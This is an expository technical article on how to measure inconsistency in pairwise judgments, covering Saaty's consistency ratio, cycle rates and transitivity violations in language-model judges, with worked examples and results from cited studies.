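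Discarding matrices is also harsher than Saaty intended. According to Sato and Tan, he wanted decision makers who got a high value to find and reconsider their inconsistent judgments. That isn't possible in a postal survey, so researchers discard the answers.

### The objections, and the replies

CR divides a matrix's CI by the average CI of random matrices, which doesn't show how much random matrices vary. Some are nearly consistent by luck. *Refined thresholds for inconsistency* (Ágoston and Csató, 2025) measures how often this happens with four items when the judge has skipped two of the six comparisons. The other four comparisons can take 83,521 combinations of values. A judge who picked one at random would pass the 10% rule 15% to 16% of the time, depending on which two comparisons are missing, even with RI recalculated for each case. Larger random matrices pass far less often, because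 many more ratios have to agree by chance.

According to Comparion's page, a good CR is weak evidence of good judgments, much as a normal body temperature is weak evidence of good health. A temperature of 104°F shows that something is wrong with a patient, but a patient at 98.6°F may still be ill. On this view, a CR of 40% or 50% is a warning, but a CR of zero does not show that the judgments are good.

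Critics also think the limit is too loose. For three items, every limit can be restated as the largest acceptable gap between the direct ratio of A to C and the indirect ratio through B:

| Limit for three items | Largest acceptable gap |
|---|---|
| Saaty's first rule, CI of 0.1 | Factor of 3.8 |
| CR of 10% | Factor of 2.8 |
| CR of 5% | Factor of 2.1 |
| Koczkodaj's index of 1/3 | Factor of 1.5 |

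(The two CR rows use Saaty's RI of 0.58.) Koczkodaj and Szybowski criticized the looser limits with an example about three bars of equal length. A judge correctly rates A equal to B and B equal to C, but rates A twice as long as C. The error is obvious, yet the CR is about 5%, so the matrix passes even Saaty's stricter limit for three items.

Garuti (2018), in *Reflections on Common Misunderstanding When Using AHP*, replied that CR assesses the whole matrix, not single entries, and that the error in the final weights is what matters. In the example, the weights are 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26 instead of one third each. On Garuti's own measure of similarity, the two sets of weights are 85.7% compatible, and he counts anything above 85% as close enough. That cutoff is a rule of thumb, as is the CR cutoff he uses it to defend. The judge has also turned a three-way tie into a ranking, which would matter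 to an overseer choosing between three models.

Garuti accepts the related objection that the CR tolerates a larger single error as the number of items grows. With 15 equal items, a judge could rate one of them 50 times as good as another and still have an acceptable CR. He answers that nobody should compare more than nine items at once, or items that differ by more than about a factor of ten. But even within those limits, if nine items are equal and the judge rates one pair 9 to 1, the most extreme error the scale allows, the CR is still acceptable, at about 0.05.

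Garuti concedes that 10% "could be too lax for some cases", and suggests 6% or 7% for matrices with more than three items. He also calls the index "a thermometer not a goal", and gives a good reason not to pursue a low CR for its own sake. Suppose the judge rates bar A twice as long as each of B and C, and rates B and C equal. The matrix is now perfectly consistent, but the weights are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, which are further from the true values than before.

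Saaty's own replies mostly defend inconsistency and the scale, not the 10% figure. Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, argue that allowing modest inconsistency lets the method treat decisions realistically. They answer proposals to change the 1–9 scale by saying that it has a theoretical derivation and did well against many other scales on problems with known answers. Saaty's *Decision-Making with the AHP* adds that human judgment of intangibles is bound to be inconsistent, and that moving towards near consistency in light of new information could make the priorities more valid. Lowering the CR without new information gives no such reason to expect better weights.

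The remaining objection is that the same CR may indicate different levels of inconsistency in matrices of different sizes. Obata and Shiraishi propose a test that removes each item from a matrix in turn, calculates the index for the remaining items, and averages the results. If the index is comparable across sizes, this average should equal the value for the full matrix. Peláez and Lamata's index passes exactly, because it is an average over triples and each triple appears in the same number of smaller matrices. In simulations with 3,000 random matrices of each size, CR came close to passing for five to seven items but not for four. Dividing by RI therefore makes CR mostly comparable across sizes, as Saaty intended, at least for random matrices, but the smallest matrices still need their own limits.

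### Attempts to derive a limit

Luis Vargas, a colleague of Saaty's, tried to justify the 10% limit mathematically for three items. *On Vargas's Proof of Consistency Test for 3 x 3 Comparison Matrices* (Chen, Chu and Lin, 2002) describes his argument. He rescaled the matrix's columns so that a consistent judge's numbers would be equal within each row, which would make the row's arithmetic and geometric means equal too. Vargas required the two means to differ by less than 10% and calculated that CI would then be 0.0417. For the random index he used 0.4532, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. Dividing CI by this gives 0.092, just under 0.1, so he concluded that 10% was a reasonable limit.

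Chen and colleagues found two faults in Vargas's argument. First, Vargas treated the solution of his inequalities as a single point, but it is an interval. When they corrected this, the ratio still stayed below 10%. The second fault is fatal, because the 10% in the conclusion comes from the 10% in the assumption. If the two means may differ by 20%, for example, the ratio stays below 20%. Chen and colleagues proved that the argument supports every limit above about 8.1%, so it gives no reason to choose 10% in particular.

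The geometric consistency index (GCI) took its limits directly from Saaty's. Aguarón and Moreno-Jiménez (2003), in *The geometric consistency index*, wanted users of GCI to have a limit they could interpret in the same way as the 10% rule, and expressly left aside whether CR itself was valid. When inconsistency is small, GCI is approximately CI multiplied by 2*n*/(*n* − 2), so a CR of 10% corresponds to:

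$$GCI_{\text{limit}} \approx \frac{2n}{n-2} \times 0.1 \times RI$$

This gives their GCI limits of about 0.31 for three items, 0.35 for four and 0.37 for more than four. A later paper, *Dynamic Thresholds of Geometric Consistency Index Associated with Pairwise Comparison Matrix* (Lin, Kou and colleagues, 2022), lists the first two figures beside Saaty's revised CR limits of 5% and 8%. This is misleading because all three GCI limits correspond to a CR of 10%. For three items, a CR of 5% would correspond to a GCI of about 0.16.

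Lin and colleagues treat the gaps between the stated and fitted ratios as random errors and use a chi-square test to decide whether the gaps are too large. The limit depends on the number of items, the significance level and a coefficient *k*, the inconsistency the analyst expects from the judge as a share of random inconsistency. With *k* at 0.1 and a 5% significance level, the GCI limit is about 0.91 for three items and 0.53 for nine, much looser than the limits above.

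Unlike a fixed cut-off, the test makes the risk of rejecting a reasonable matrix explicit. But the analyst has to choose *k* and cannot derive it from the verdicts. The test also assumes that the gaps are independent, which is false for three items because all three gaps are always the same size.

### The 10% rule in language-model systems

Developers have applied the rule unchanged to language models. Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, had language models apply Saaty's whole method to legal questions, from choosing criteria and comparing them in pairs to scoring the possible answers. They also built a benchmark from questions that law students annotated in pairs. They kept a group's annotations only if, among other conditions, the CR was below 0.1. They removed 12 of the 20 sets because the criteria were invalid or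 inconsistent.

*Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) also cites a CR of 0.1 as the limit for reliable results. In its system, a language model scores texts on several criteria, and a formula turns the scores into a pairwise comparison matrix. The paper notes that the formula makes the matrix consistent by design. A low CR is therefore guaranteed and cannot show whether the model's scores were any good.

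Saaty's argument about learning does not easily justify the 10% threshold for a language model. A person may contradict an earlier answer because making the comparisons has changed their mind. A model that answers each comparison in a separate call has no memory of the earlier ones, so its contradictions cannot come from such learning.

The random index (RI) may not suit the many judges that return probabilities, because it assumes ratios drawn from Saaty's 17 values. If a judge drew each win probability uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the overseer read the odds as ratios, the RI for three items would be 0.77 instead of 0.52. The 10% rule would then accept a CI almost 50% higher. There is also no obvious reason to choose a uniform distribution over one with most probabilities near 0 or 1.

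An empirical justification would be better. Han and colleagues took their questions from an existing benchmark with known answers, so one could check whether the sets of annotations with a CR below 0.1 were more accurate than the others, and whether 0.1 separated more accurate sets from less accurate ones better than 0.05 or 0.2 did. The right limit might well differ between tasks and models.

### The coin-tossing judge

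The baseline for cycle rates is easier to interpret because it does not depend on a scale. A judge that decides each comparison by coin toss makes each triple circular with probability one quarter. Eight items form 56 triples, so this judge produces 14 circular triples on average. The maximum is 20, so its average ζ is 1 − 14/20 = 0.3. A reader who assumes that random verdicts give a ζ of 0 would mistake this score for evidence of some consistency.

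Kendall and Babington Smith built their significance test on this baseline. The test asks how often a coin-tosser would produce as few circles as the judge did. With a small number of items, one can count all the possible tournaments. For larger sets, the usual approach is to calculate

$$\chi^2 = \frac{8}{n-4}\left[\frac{1}{4}\binom{n}{3} - T + \frac{1}{2}\right] + \nu, \qquad \nu = \frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{(n-4)^2}$$

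and compare it with a chi-square distribution with ν degrees of freedom. Here *T* is the number of circular triads. For eight items, ν is 21 and the formula reduces to 50 − 2*T*. A judge with eight circles scores 34, above the 5% critical value of 32.7, so the overseer can reject coin-tossing. A judge with nine scores 32 and narrowly misses. A cycle rate of 14% is therefore enough to pass.

With few items, nothing is enough. A coin-tosser produces no circles at all with probability *n*! divided by 2 to the power of the number of pairs:

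| Items | Chance that a coin-tosser produces no circles | Coin-tosser's average ζ | ζ when 5% of triples are circular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 37.5% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 11.7% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 2.2% | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.02% | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| 30 | Almost 0 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 100 | Almost 0 | 0.03 | 0.81 |

The values in the last column are averages over many tournaments, because a single small tournament cannot have a rate of exactly 5%. With five answers or fewer, even a perfect ζ of 1 on one prompt does not rule out random choice at the 5% level, so an overseer has to pool many prompts. With four answers per prompt, a judge choosing at random would produce at least one circle in 62.5% of prompts. Liu and colleagues found a rate of 5.0% for GPT-5.2, so across all the prompts it was clearly not choosing at random.

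Beating the baseline shows only that the verdicts follow some order. Suppose a judge compares every pair among eight answers, four good and four bad. It always prefers a good answer to a bad one but tosses a coin between two from the same group. Circles can occur only within a group, so there are two on average, and ζ averages 0.9. The judge passes the test easily, although 12 of its 28 verdicts are coin tosses and it is useless for finding the best of the four good answers. The order a judge follows also may not be the one the overseer cares about, as with the judge that prefers longer answers.

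Failing to beat the baseline proves little either. In the earlier five-answer example, ζ was 0.4, below the coin-tosser's average of 0.5, even though nine of the ten verdicts agreed with a single ranking.

Researchers also count circles to test whether a judge's verdicts depart from a model in which each item has one strength. A judge's verdicts can be far from random and still depart from such a model, as GPT-4-Turbo's win rates did. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) found in simulations that the Kendall and Babington Smith test has limited power to detect these departures. The paper attributes this to the test's reliance on triads, which capture only local disagreements. A low count of circles therefore does not establish that Bradley–Terry scores describe the judge well.

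### Why ζ changes with the number of items

The last column of the table shows ζ falling from 0.95 to 0.81 while the cycle rate stays at 5%. Pokharel and colleagues trace this to the factor that converts a cycle rate *r* into ζ, which has a simple closed form:

$$\zeta = 1 - r \times f(n), \qquad f(n) = \begin{cases} 4(n-2)/(n+1) & n \text{ odd} \\ 4(n-1)/(n+2) & n \text{ even} \end{cases}$$

The factor is 1 for three items, 2.8 for eight and 3.6 for 30, and it approaches 4. At a constant cycle rate, ζ therefore falls towards 1 − 4*r*. (Their formal definition of *r* divides the number of circles by the number of pairs, which is a misprint. Their description of *r* as a share of triples, and all their later formulas, require the number of triples.)

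A ζ of 0.85 from eight answers and a ζ of 0.82 from 30 thus correspond to similar cycle rates, 5.4% and 5.0%. The 30-answer tournament has the lower ζ even though its verdicts are slightly more consistent. Reporting the cycle rate, or at least the number of items, avoids this confusion. The cycle rate also passes Obata and Shiraishi's test exactly, for the same reason as Peláez and Lamata's index.

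Adding items may change the cycle rate itself, depending on which items are added. Pokharel and colleagues analyse a Bradley–Terry judge whose items are equally spaced in strength. Each new item extends the range, so most triples come to contain only items that are far apart in strength, and these rarely produce cycles. The expected number of cyclic triples grows in proportion to *n*, the number of items, while the maximum possible number grows in proportion to *n*³, so ζ rises towards 1.

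In their data from language models, by contrast, the cycle rate hardly changed with the number of items. They treat this as a difference between real judges and the model. But they varied the number by taking random subsets of one large set of cases, and for any judge, a random subset has the same expected cycle rate as the full set. Random subsets of the equally spaced items would show the same stability. The result is useful because it means a random sample of cases can stand in for the whole collection. It does not predict how the cycle rate will change when an overseer adds cases of a new kind, such as answers from a group of models that are all about equally good.

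### When some comparisons are missing

When the judge has skipped some pairs at random, the overseer can still estimate ζ by applying *f*(*n*) to the cycle rate among complete triples. In simulations by Pokharel and colleagues, this estimate was right on average with as few as 20% of the pairs, but a single estimate can be very imprecise. With 30 items and 20% of the pairs, only about 32 triples are complete, and one more cycle among them lowers the estimate by 0.11. The estimate can even be negative, although the true ζ can't be. Rounding negative estimates up to zero would make the average too high.

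Ratio indices need more care when comparisons are missing. One way to calculate CI is to fill the gaps with whatever values make the matrix as consistent as possible. This makes the judge look more consistent, so the ordinary random index (RI) is too high a benchmark. For four items with two gaps, Ágoston and Csató put RI at 0.306, compared with 0.884 for a complete matrix. In a later paper, they found that even this figure is too coarse, because RI also depends on which comparisons are missing.

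In one of their examples, the choice of RI decides whether a judge passes. The judge rates A twice as good as B, B four times as good as C, C twice as good as D, and A five times as good as D. The first three ratings imply that A is 16 times as good as D, not 5. Filling in the two missing comparisons to make CI as low as possible gives a CI of 0.0284. Dividing by the RI for complete matrices gives a CR of 0.03, which passes easily. The RI for matrices with two gaps gives 0.093, which barely passes, and the RI for this particular pattern of gaps, 0.265, gives 0.107, which fails.

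The wrong random index can hide inconsistency while the data are still coming in. *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* (2026) follows a matrix from an experiment that recorded each answer in order. When calculated with the random index for complete matrices, the matrix's consistency ratio appeared to stay below 0.1 throughout.

The four comparisons in Ágoston and Csató's example form a ring and contain no complete triple, so the cycle rate cannot be calculated. If A had beaten B, B had beaten C, C had beaten D and D had beaten A, the judge would have contradicted itself, and an overseer counting only circular triads would have missed it. A longer circle is certain to contain a circular triad only if the judge has compared every pair, so in sparse data the overseer has to search for longer circles as well.

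In *Inconsistency indices for incomplete pairwise comparisons matrices*, Kułakowski and Talaga (2019) propose a sensible way to choose between indices when some comparisons are missing, which is to delete comparisons at random and see how much each index changes. An overseer can do the same with a complete tournament from an earlier run before deciding how many comparisons to skip in the next.

### How precise is a cycle rate?

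Triples overlap, since with *n* items each verdict belongs to *n* − 2 of them. A confidence interval that treats triples as independent observations is therefore probably too narrow. For example, if an overseer finds that 5% of 3,000 triples are circular, this method gives a 95% interval of 4.2% to 5.8%.

If a judge decides by coin toss, knowing that one triple is circular doesn't change the chance that another is. Two triples can share at most one pair, and each has a one in four chance of being circular whichever way that verdict goes. Real judges have preferences, so one verdict against the general order can make several triples circular at once.

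Suppose the 3,000 triples come from 300 prompts with five answers each, and that every prompt with any circles has exactly three, as in the earlier worked example. The 150 circles then come from 50 prompts. Treating each prompt as one observation widens the interval to about 3.7% to 6.3%.

The simplest way to get such an interval is to resample prompts. The overseer draws 300 prompts from the original 300, allowing repeats, keeps all the verdicts on each prompt together, and calculates the cycle rate. The overseer repeats this a few thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. To compare two judges on the same prompts, the overseer uses each draw for both judges and records the difference between their cycle rates.

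Resampling prompts does not work for a single large tournament, such as 30 households ranked once, because there is only one prompt. The overseer can rerun the judge to measure how much the rate varies between runs, but needs several sets of households to measure how much it varies from one set to another.

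## What makes a judge contradict itself?

A cycle rate depends on the items and the procedure as well as on the judge. The Bradley–Terry model shows how much the items alone can matter. Suppose a judge compares three items whose strengths are evenly spaced, and draws each verdict independently:

| Gap in strength between neighbours | Chance that the better neighbour wins | Chance that the best beats the worst | Chance of a circular triad |
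|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 12.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% | 2.8% |

The judge is the same in every row, yet its cycle rate falls from 25% to under 3%. For any three items, the chance is:

$$P(\text{circle}) = \frac{2\,w_A w_B w_C}{(w_A+w_B)(w_B+w_C)(w_A+w_C)}$$

The 2 appears because the two possible circles, one in each direction, are equally likely.

A single close pair produces few circles. If A and B are equal and C is 4 below them, the chance of a circle is only 1.8%, because a circle requires C to beat one of them and C almost always loses to both.

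The model measures strength relative to the judge's own noise. A careful judge comparing similar answers and a careless judge comparing very different ones may therefore both face strength gaps of 1. Both will then have a cycle rate of 12.7%, so overseers can't distinguish them by that rate alone.

### The same people on two tasks

Bozóki, Dezső and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of pairwise comparison matrices*, gave the same people two kinds of task. Their 227 students at Corvinus University of Budapest produced 454 matrices. In one task, the students looked at an imaginary map and said which of two countries was larger, and by what factor. In the other, they said which of two summer houses they preferred, and how strongly. Each student compared four, six or eight items. The average CRs were:

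| Items | Countries | Summer houses |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7% | 9.1% |
| 6 | 0.8% | 10.3% |
| 8 | 1.4% | 12.6% |

The students were roughly ten times as inconsistent about summer houses as about countries. Since the same people did both tasks, differences between judges cannot explain the gap. The answer scales may explain some of it. Students could call a country 1.3 times as large as another, but for the houses they had Saaty's scale, whose coarser steps add rounding errors. Circles do not depend on such rounding, though, and they show the same pattern. Of the 38 matrices that contained a circular triad, 34 came from the summer houses. (Ten of the 38 still passed the 10% rule, including one with five circular triads.)

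Inconsistency also rose with the number of items. Only one of the 38 matrices had four items, while 30 had eight. Much of this rise is expected because eight items form 14 times as many triples as four, which gives more chances for inconsistency. But CR also rose, whereas errors of a constant size would leave it roughly level over this range.

Bozóki and colleagues tracked CR as the students answered and found that it rose in an almost straight line, as it would if the size of the students' errors stayed constant. Growing tiredness, which is plausible when eight items need 28 comparisons, would have made the line curve upwards, but they found no significant curve. The larger sets also contained houses and countries that the smaller sets lacked, and these may have been harder to compare.

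The order of the questions made no difference to the students' final CR. Some students compared the first item with all the others before moving on, some answered in random order, and some followed a scheme that keeps appearances of the same item far apart. For language models, the order of the two answers within the prompt matters much more.

### Close pairs and position bias

Xu and colleagues tested the effects of both closeness and position on two OpenAI models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each judge compared three models' answers to the 805 AlpacaEval instructions. They showed the judge every pair in both orders and averaged the results. They chose four sets of models by their win rates on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, so that only some sets contained close pairs.

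The table gives the share of instructions with non-transitive verdicts. The "ties" columns treat near-even averages as ties, and the "no ties" columns count every preference.

| Models compared, with leaderboard win rates | GPT-4-Turbo, ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (51%), Qwen1.5-72B (27%), Mistral-7B (15%) | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
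| GPT-4o (51%), Qwen1.5-72B (27%), Claude 3 Sonnet (26%) | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Yi-34B (30%), Qwen1.5-72B (27%), Mistral-7B (15%) | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen1.5-72B (27%), Claude 3 Sonnet (26%), GPT-4 (22%) | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

GPT-4-Turbo contradicted itself most when all three models were close in strength, as expected from the Bradley–Terry calculation. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern when they extended the analysis to every set of three among 20 models.

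GPT-3.5-Turbo's violation rate was much higher and barely changed from set to set because of position bias. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on at least one of the three pairs. If a judge always picks the answer shown first, its average score across the two orders is exactly 0.5, which counts as a tie. Two such ties and one clear preference among the three pairs make a violation.

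When every preference counts, however slight, most of GPT-3.5-Turbo's violations disappear, and on two of the four sets it looks more consistent than GPT-4-Turbo. Which judge looks better on those two sets therefore depends on whether an average of 0.51 counts as a tie. Xu and colleagues suspect that once position bias cancels out, other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, determine GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts. Such biases produce transitive verdicts.

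Position also mattered for GPT-4-Turbo. In the closest set, all three of its verdicts stayed the same on 217 instructions when the answer order was swapped, and only one of those instructions was non-transitive. Of the other 588 instructions, 67 (11%) were non-transitive. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is a major cause but not the only one, since some violations occur without it. In this set, only one instruction supports the claim that there are other causes. The claim that position bias is a major cause also needs some caution, because position sways a verdict most easily when two answers are nearly equal, so closeness could be causing both the flipped verdicts and the contradictions.

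Comparing each pair in both orders helps a judge that is only moderately biased. For GPT-4-Turbo, this reduced violations by 17% to 44% compared with choosing one order at random, and it helped least with the closest set. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it slightly increased violations because it turned so many verdicts into ties.

Xu and colleagues then tried different prompts on the closest set. Some asked GPT-4-Turbo to reason before answering, some gave it a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the instruction, and some allowed it to declare a tie. The figures are numbers of instructions out of 805:

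| Prompt | All three verdicts survive a swap | Non-transitive, ties | Non-transitive, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Direct answer, checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Reasoning | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Reasoning, checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 |
| Reasoning, judge may declare a tie | 210 | 144 | 92 |
| Reasoning, checklist, judge may declare a tie | 181 | 193 | 139 |

Reasoning made the verdicts less dependent on position but doubled the number of contradictions, which is odd if position bias is the main cause. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning brings out the judge's own criteria, which may conflict with those on the checklist. Averaging the probabilities from the two orders may also contribute. A model that reasons before giving a verdict tends to assign it a probability near 0 or 1. If its verdicts in the two orders are opposite, the average is almost exactly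 0.5, and the result is either a tie or a slight preference due to chance.

Letting the judge declare ties increased violations when every remaining preference counted, however slight. Without the checklist, they rose from 47 to 92. When near-even averages were already treated as ties, violations rose slightly in some cases and fell slightly in others.

### Ranking by round robin

Rankings based on one baseline model depend on which baseline is chosen, so Xu and colleagues proposed comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry strengths to the results. They checked the resulting ranking of 20 models against the style-adjusted ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers.

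Twenty models form 190 pairs. The published rank correlations imply these numbers of pairs in the wrong order:

| Method | No correction for length | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| One baseline (AlpacaEval) | 35 | 17 |
| Round robin | 30 | 13 |

The round robin put four or five more pairs in the right order, while correcting for the judge's preference for longer answers fixed 17 or 18. A preference for length is transitive, so no cycle rate can detect it. In this experiment, it put several times more pairs in the wrong order than the use of a single baseline did.

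The round robin's advantage may not come from dealing with contradictions, because it also uses far more data, with each model meeting 19 opponents instead of one. Xu and colleagues found that a smaller tournament, in which a new model meets only about five of 20 opponents, ranked models almost as well. It matches the new model with opponents of similar strength, which makes each comparison more informative.

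### Newer judges

GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo date from 2023, so their rates say little about current judges. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested three later models on questions that need detailed answers of several sentences. Each model made every comparison three times, and the majority verdict counted:

| Judge | Transitivity violations | Agreement with human preferences |
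|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 69% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.2% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% | 68% |

The violation rates differ by a factor of three, while agreement with people hardly differs. The rates may also overstate how common cycles are. The paper calls a triple untestable when the first two verdicts rule out a cycle. If the rates exclude those triples, a judge choosing at random would have a violation rate of 50% instead of 25%, and the three reported rates would correspond to cycles in roughly 2%, 4% and 6% of all triples.

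Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested newer judges still, and varied the items while keeping the judge fixed. They collected two sets of six answers to each of 650 questions. The answers in the easy set came from six models of very different ability. Those in the hard set all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which resembles training, where a judge has to choose between several answers from one model. Each judge compared every pair in both orders. The table shows how often its two verdicts disagreed:

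| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% |
| Human annotators | 15% | 33% |

All 13 language models in the main comparison did worse on the hard set. (For the human annotators, Feng and colleagues gave the two orders to different people, so those figures include disagreement between people.)

As a measure of global logical consistency, Feng and colleagues also counted the fewest changes to a judge's verdicts that would make them fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. For GPT-5-Chat on the hard set, this averaged 6.70 out of 30 verdicts per question. But a pair with conflicting verdicts always needs at least one change, and those pairs account for 6.54 of the 6.70. That leaves only 0.16 changes per question for other inconsistencies, such as circles. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the remainder is 0.33. The measure therefore mostly repeats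 the first one, showing that these judges' verdicts on close answers are easy to flip by changing the order of the answers.

Circles can also depend on the order of presentation. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) had models compare violations of seven moral principles, at several levels of severity and in both orders. At the four most severe levels, Llama 4 produced seven different circles, only two of which appeared in both orders. Position explains why the other five were unstable, but something else must explain the two that appeared in both orders.

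Difficulty varies even within one collection of items. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found that cycles in judgments of summaries were concentrated in a few documents.

### Ties

A judge that notices only large differences can break transitivity without any noise or bias. Suppose three answers deserve 70, 72 and 74 points, and the judge can detect a difference only if it exceeds three points. It will call the first two equal, and the last two, but prefer the third to the first. Each verdict is as accurate as the judge's resolution allows. If the answers deserved 70, 71 and 72, it would call all three pairs equal, with no violation. Violations appear when some differences fall just below the threshold and others just above it.

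The procedure can also create ties that the judge never declared. In the baseline method of *TrustJudge*, the judge sees each pair in both orders, and any disagreement between the two verdicts becomes a tie. *TrustJudge* counts groups of four or five answers that contain at least one violation, and attributes most of the violations to ties. Its definition of a circular violation also includes cases in which A beats B, B beats C, and A and C tie, so some of the violations it counts as circular are not true circles.

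To remove ties, *TrustJudge* adds up the probabilities that the judge gives each outcome in the two orders, then takes the most probable one. Suppose the judge gives A 60% and B 30% in one order, but A 20% and B 70% in the other. The baseline records a tie, while the sum favours B by 100 to 80. Violations fell sharply for every judge in the main comparison:

| Judge | Groups of five with a violation, baseline | With probabilities added |
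|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 6.0% |

The judges were the same before and after, so a large part of the baseline rate came from how the procedure combined their verdicts. These percentages are also higher than a cycle rate would be, because a group of five contains ten triples and counts as inconsistent if even one of them contains a violation. A rate of 15.2% could therefore mean that as few as 1.5% of triples contained a violation.

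### Scales that run out

When a judge gives ratios, the scale can force it to be inconsistent. If A is 5 times as good as B, and B is 3 times as good as C, then A is 15 times as good as C. Saaty's scale stops at 9, so the closest the judge can answer is 9. The CR is then 0.025, which passes the 10% rule. But with two ratios of 5, which imply 25, the CR is 0.101, and even a judge with perfect knowledge narrowly fails. With two ratios of 9, the CR is 0.48.

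Rounding causes the same problem at the other end of the scale. Suppose the true ratios are 1.5, 1.5 and 2.25. Rounded to whole numbers, all three become 2, and the CR is 0.05. If the true ratios are 1.4, 1.4 and 1.96, they become 1, 1 and 2, and the two false ties also break transitivity.

Scale limits and rounding cannot create a circular triad, because they never reverse a preference. They affect cardinal consistency and ties. An overseer who sees a high CR but no circular triads should check how many answers are at the end of the scale before blaming the judge.

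### Several criteria

A judge may also contradict itself because it weighs several qualities whose importance changes from pair to pair. For example, it might follow a sensible-looking rule of choosing the more accurate answer, unless the two are within one point on accuracy, in which case it chooses the clearer one.

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 |
| B | 7 | 7 |
| C | 8 | 5 |

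A judge can contradict itself if it picks the more accurate of two responses but picks the clearer one when they are close in accuracy. If A and B are close in accuracy and A is clearer, A beats B. B beats C for the same reason. But C is two points more accurate than A, so C beats A. This judge makes no random errors and would contradict itself in the same way every time.

Real tasks often contain such conflicts. Pokharel and colleagues note that policies for allocating social services often favour the most vulnerable people, while the outcomes used to evaluate caseworkers favour those who would benefit most. A judge told only to prioritise cases could switch between the two standards.

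Feng and colleagues tested whether a judge changes criteria between comparisons by having it write its criteria once per question and apply them to every pair. Disagreement between the two orders fell by 16.1%, and their second measure fell by 11.0%. This suggests judges change criteria between comparisons. But because both measures mostly count verdicts that flip with position, the experiment does not show that these changes cause many circles.

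Chawla and colleagues provide better evidence that noise and position cannot explain every contradiction. They had seven open-weight models compare 50 items in each of four categories: the populations of US cities, the half-lives of isotopes, jokes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. If a model's choices come from one ordering plus independent noise, then when it usually prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C at least as often as it prefers either A to B or B to C. The models broke this condition by more than chance allows in nearly all cases, and still did so with the wording and order of presentation held fixed.

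One explanation is that a model contains several orderings, each consistent in itself, and answers according to one of them at a time. This can produce more circular triads than tossing a coin. Suppose a model picks one of three orderings at random for each comparison: A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. The chance of a circular triad is then (2/3)³ + (1/3)³, or one in three. Under Bradley–Terry, the chance never exceeds one in four, even when the items are identical.

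When Chawla and colleagues fitted such a mixture to choices in the runaway-car dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B needed the equivalent of almost four orderings, while Gemma 4 31B needed only one. But Gemma 4 31B needed about three for jokes, so the number of orderings depends on the task as well as the model. The explanation does not cover every case. City populations involve only one criterion, and the fit gave a single ordering for Gemma 4 31B, yet the model's choices still broke the condition.

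### Panels

Several consistent judges can form an inconsistent panel. Suppose one judge values accuracy, another clarity and a third brevity, and they rank three answers as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy judge | A | B | C |
| Clarity judge | B | C | A |
| Brevity judge | C | A | B |

A panel of three judges can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. The panel then has a ζ of 0, even though each judge has a ζ of 1. Chawla and colleagues trace this possibility to Ramon Llull, who wrote about church elections in the thirteenth century. Condorcet later made it famous as the voting paradox.

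A panel of three judges comparing three answers forms a circle only if the judges hold the three orderings in the table, or the three reverse orderings. If each judge ranked the answers at random, it would form a circle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6%. Panels whose judges mostly agree will form circles less often. Feng and colleagues tested two panels of three language models, and both were slightly more consistent than their best member.

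A judge can be transitive on every instruction and still produce a cycle in the overall win rates, because each instruction acts as a voter. This can happen when one model writes the best code, another the best essays and a third the best summaries. A cycle on a leaderboard therefore doesn't prove that the judge contradicted itself on any instruction.

### Which causes are faults of the judge?

Position bias is always a fault, because the order of two answers has nothing to do with their quality. Random error is also a fault when the two answers differ widely in quality, because a competent judge would nearly always give the same verdict on such pairs.

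Contradictions on close pairs are harder to interpret. If two answers are equally good, there is no correct verdict, and a judge that must pick one can do no better than choose at random. The procedure causes the resulting circular verdicts by forbidding ties. If the answers differ slightly and another judge can reliably tell which is better, the first judge is not sensitive enough to small differences. A judge that declares ties because it cannot detect such differences has the same kind of weakness, but in that case it matters only if the overseer needs finer distinctions.

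The designer is responsible for a scale's limits and rounding, and for the ties a procedure creates by merging conflicting verdicts, although many of those conflicts come from the judge's position bias. A panel's circular preferences come from majority voting, so replacing a member with a more consistent one would not necessarily remove them.

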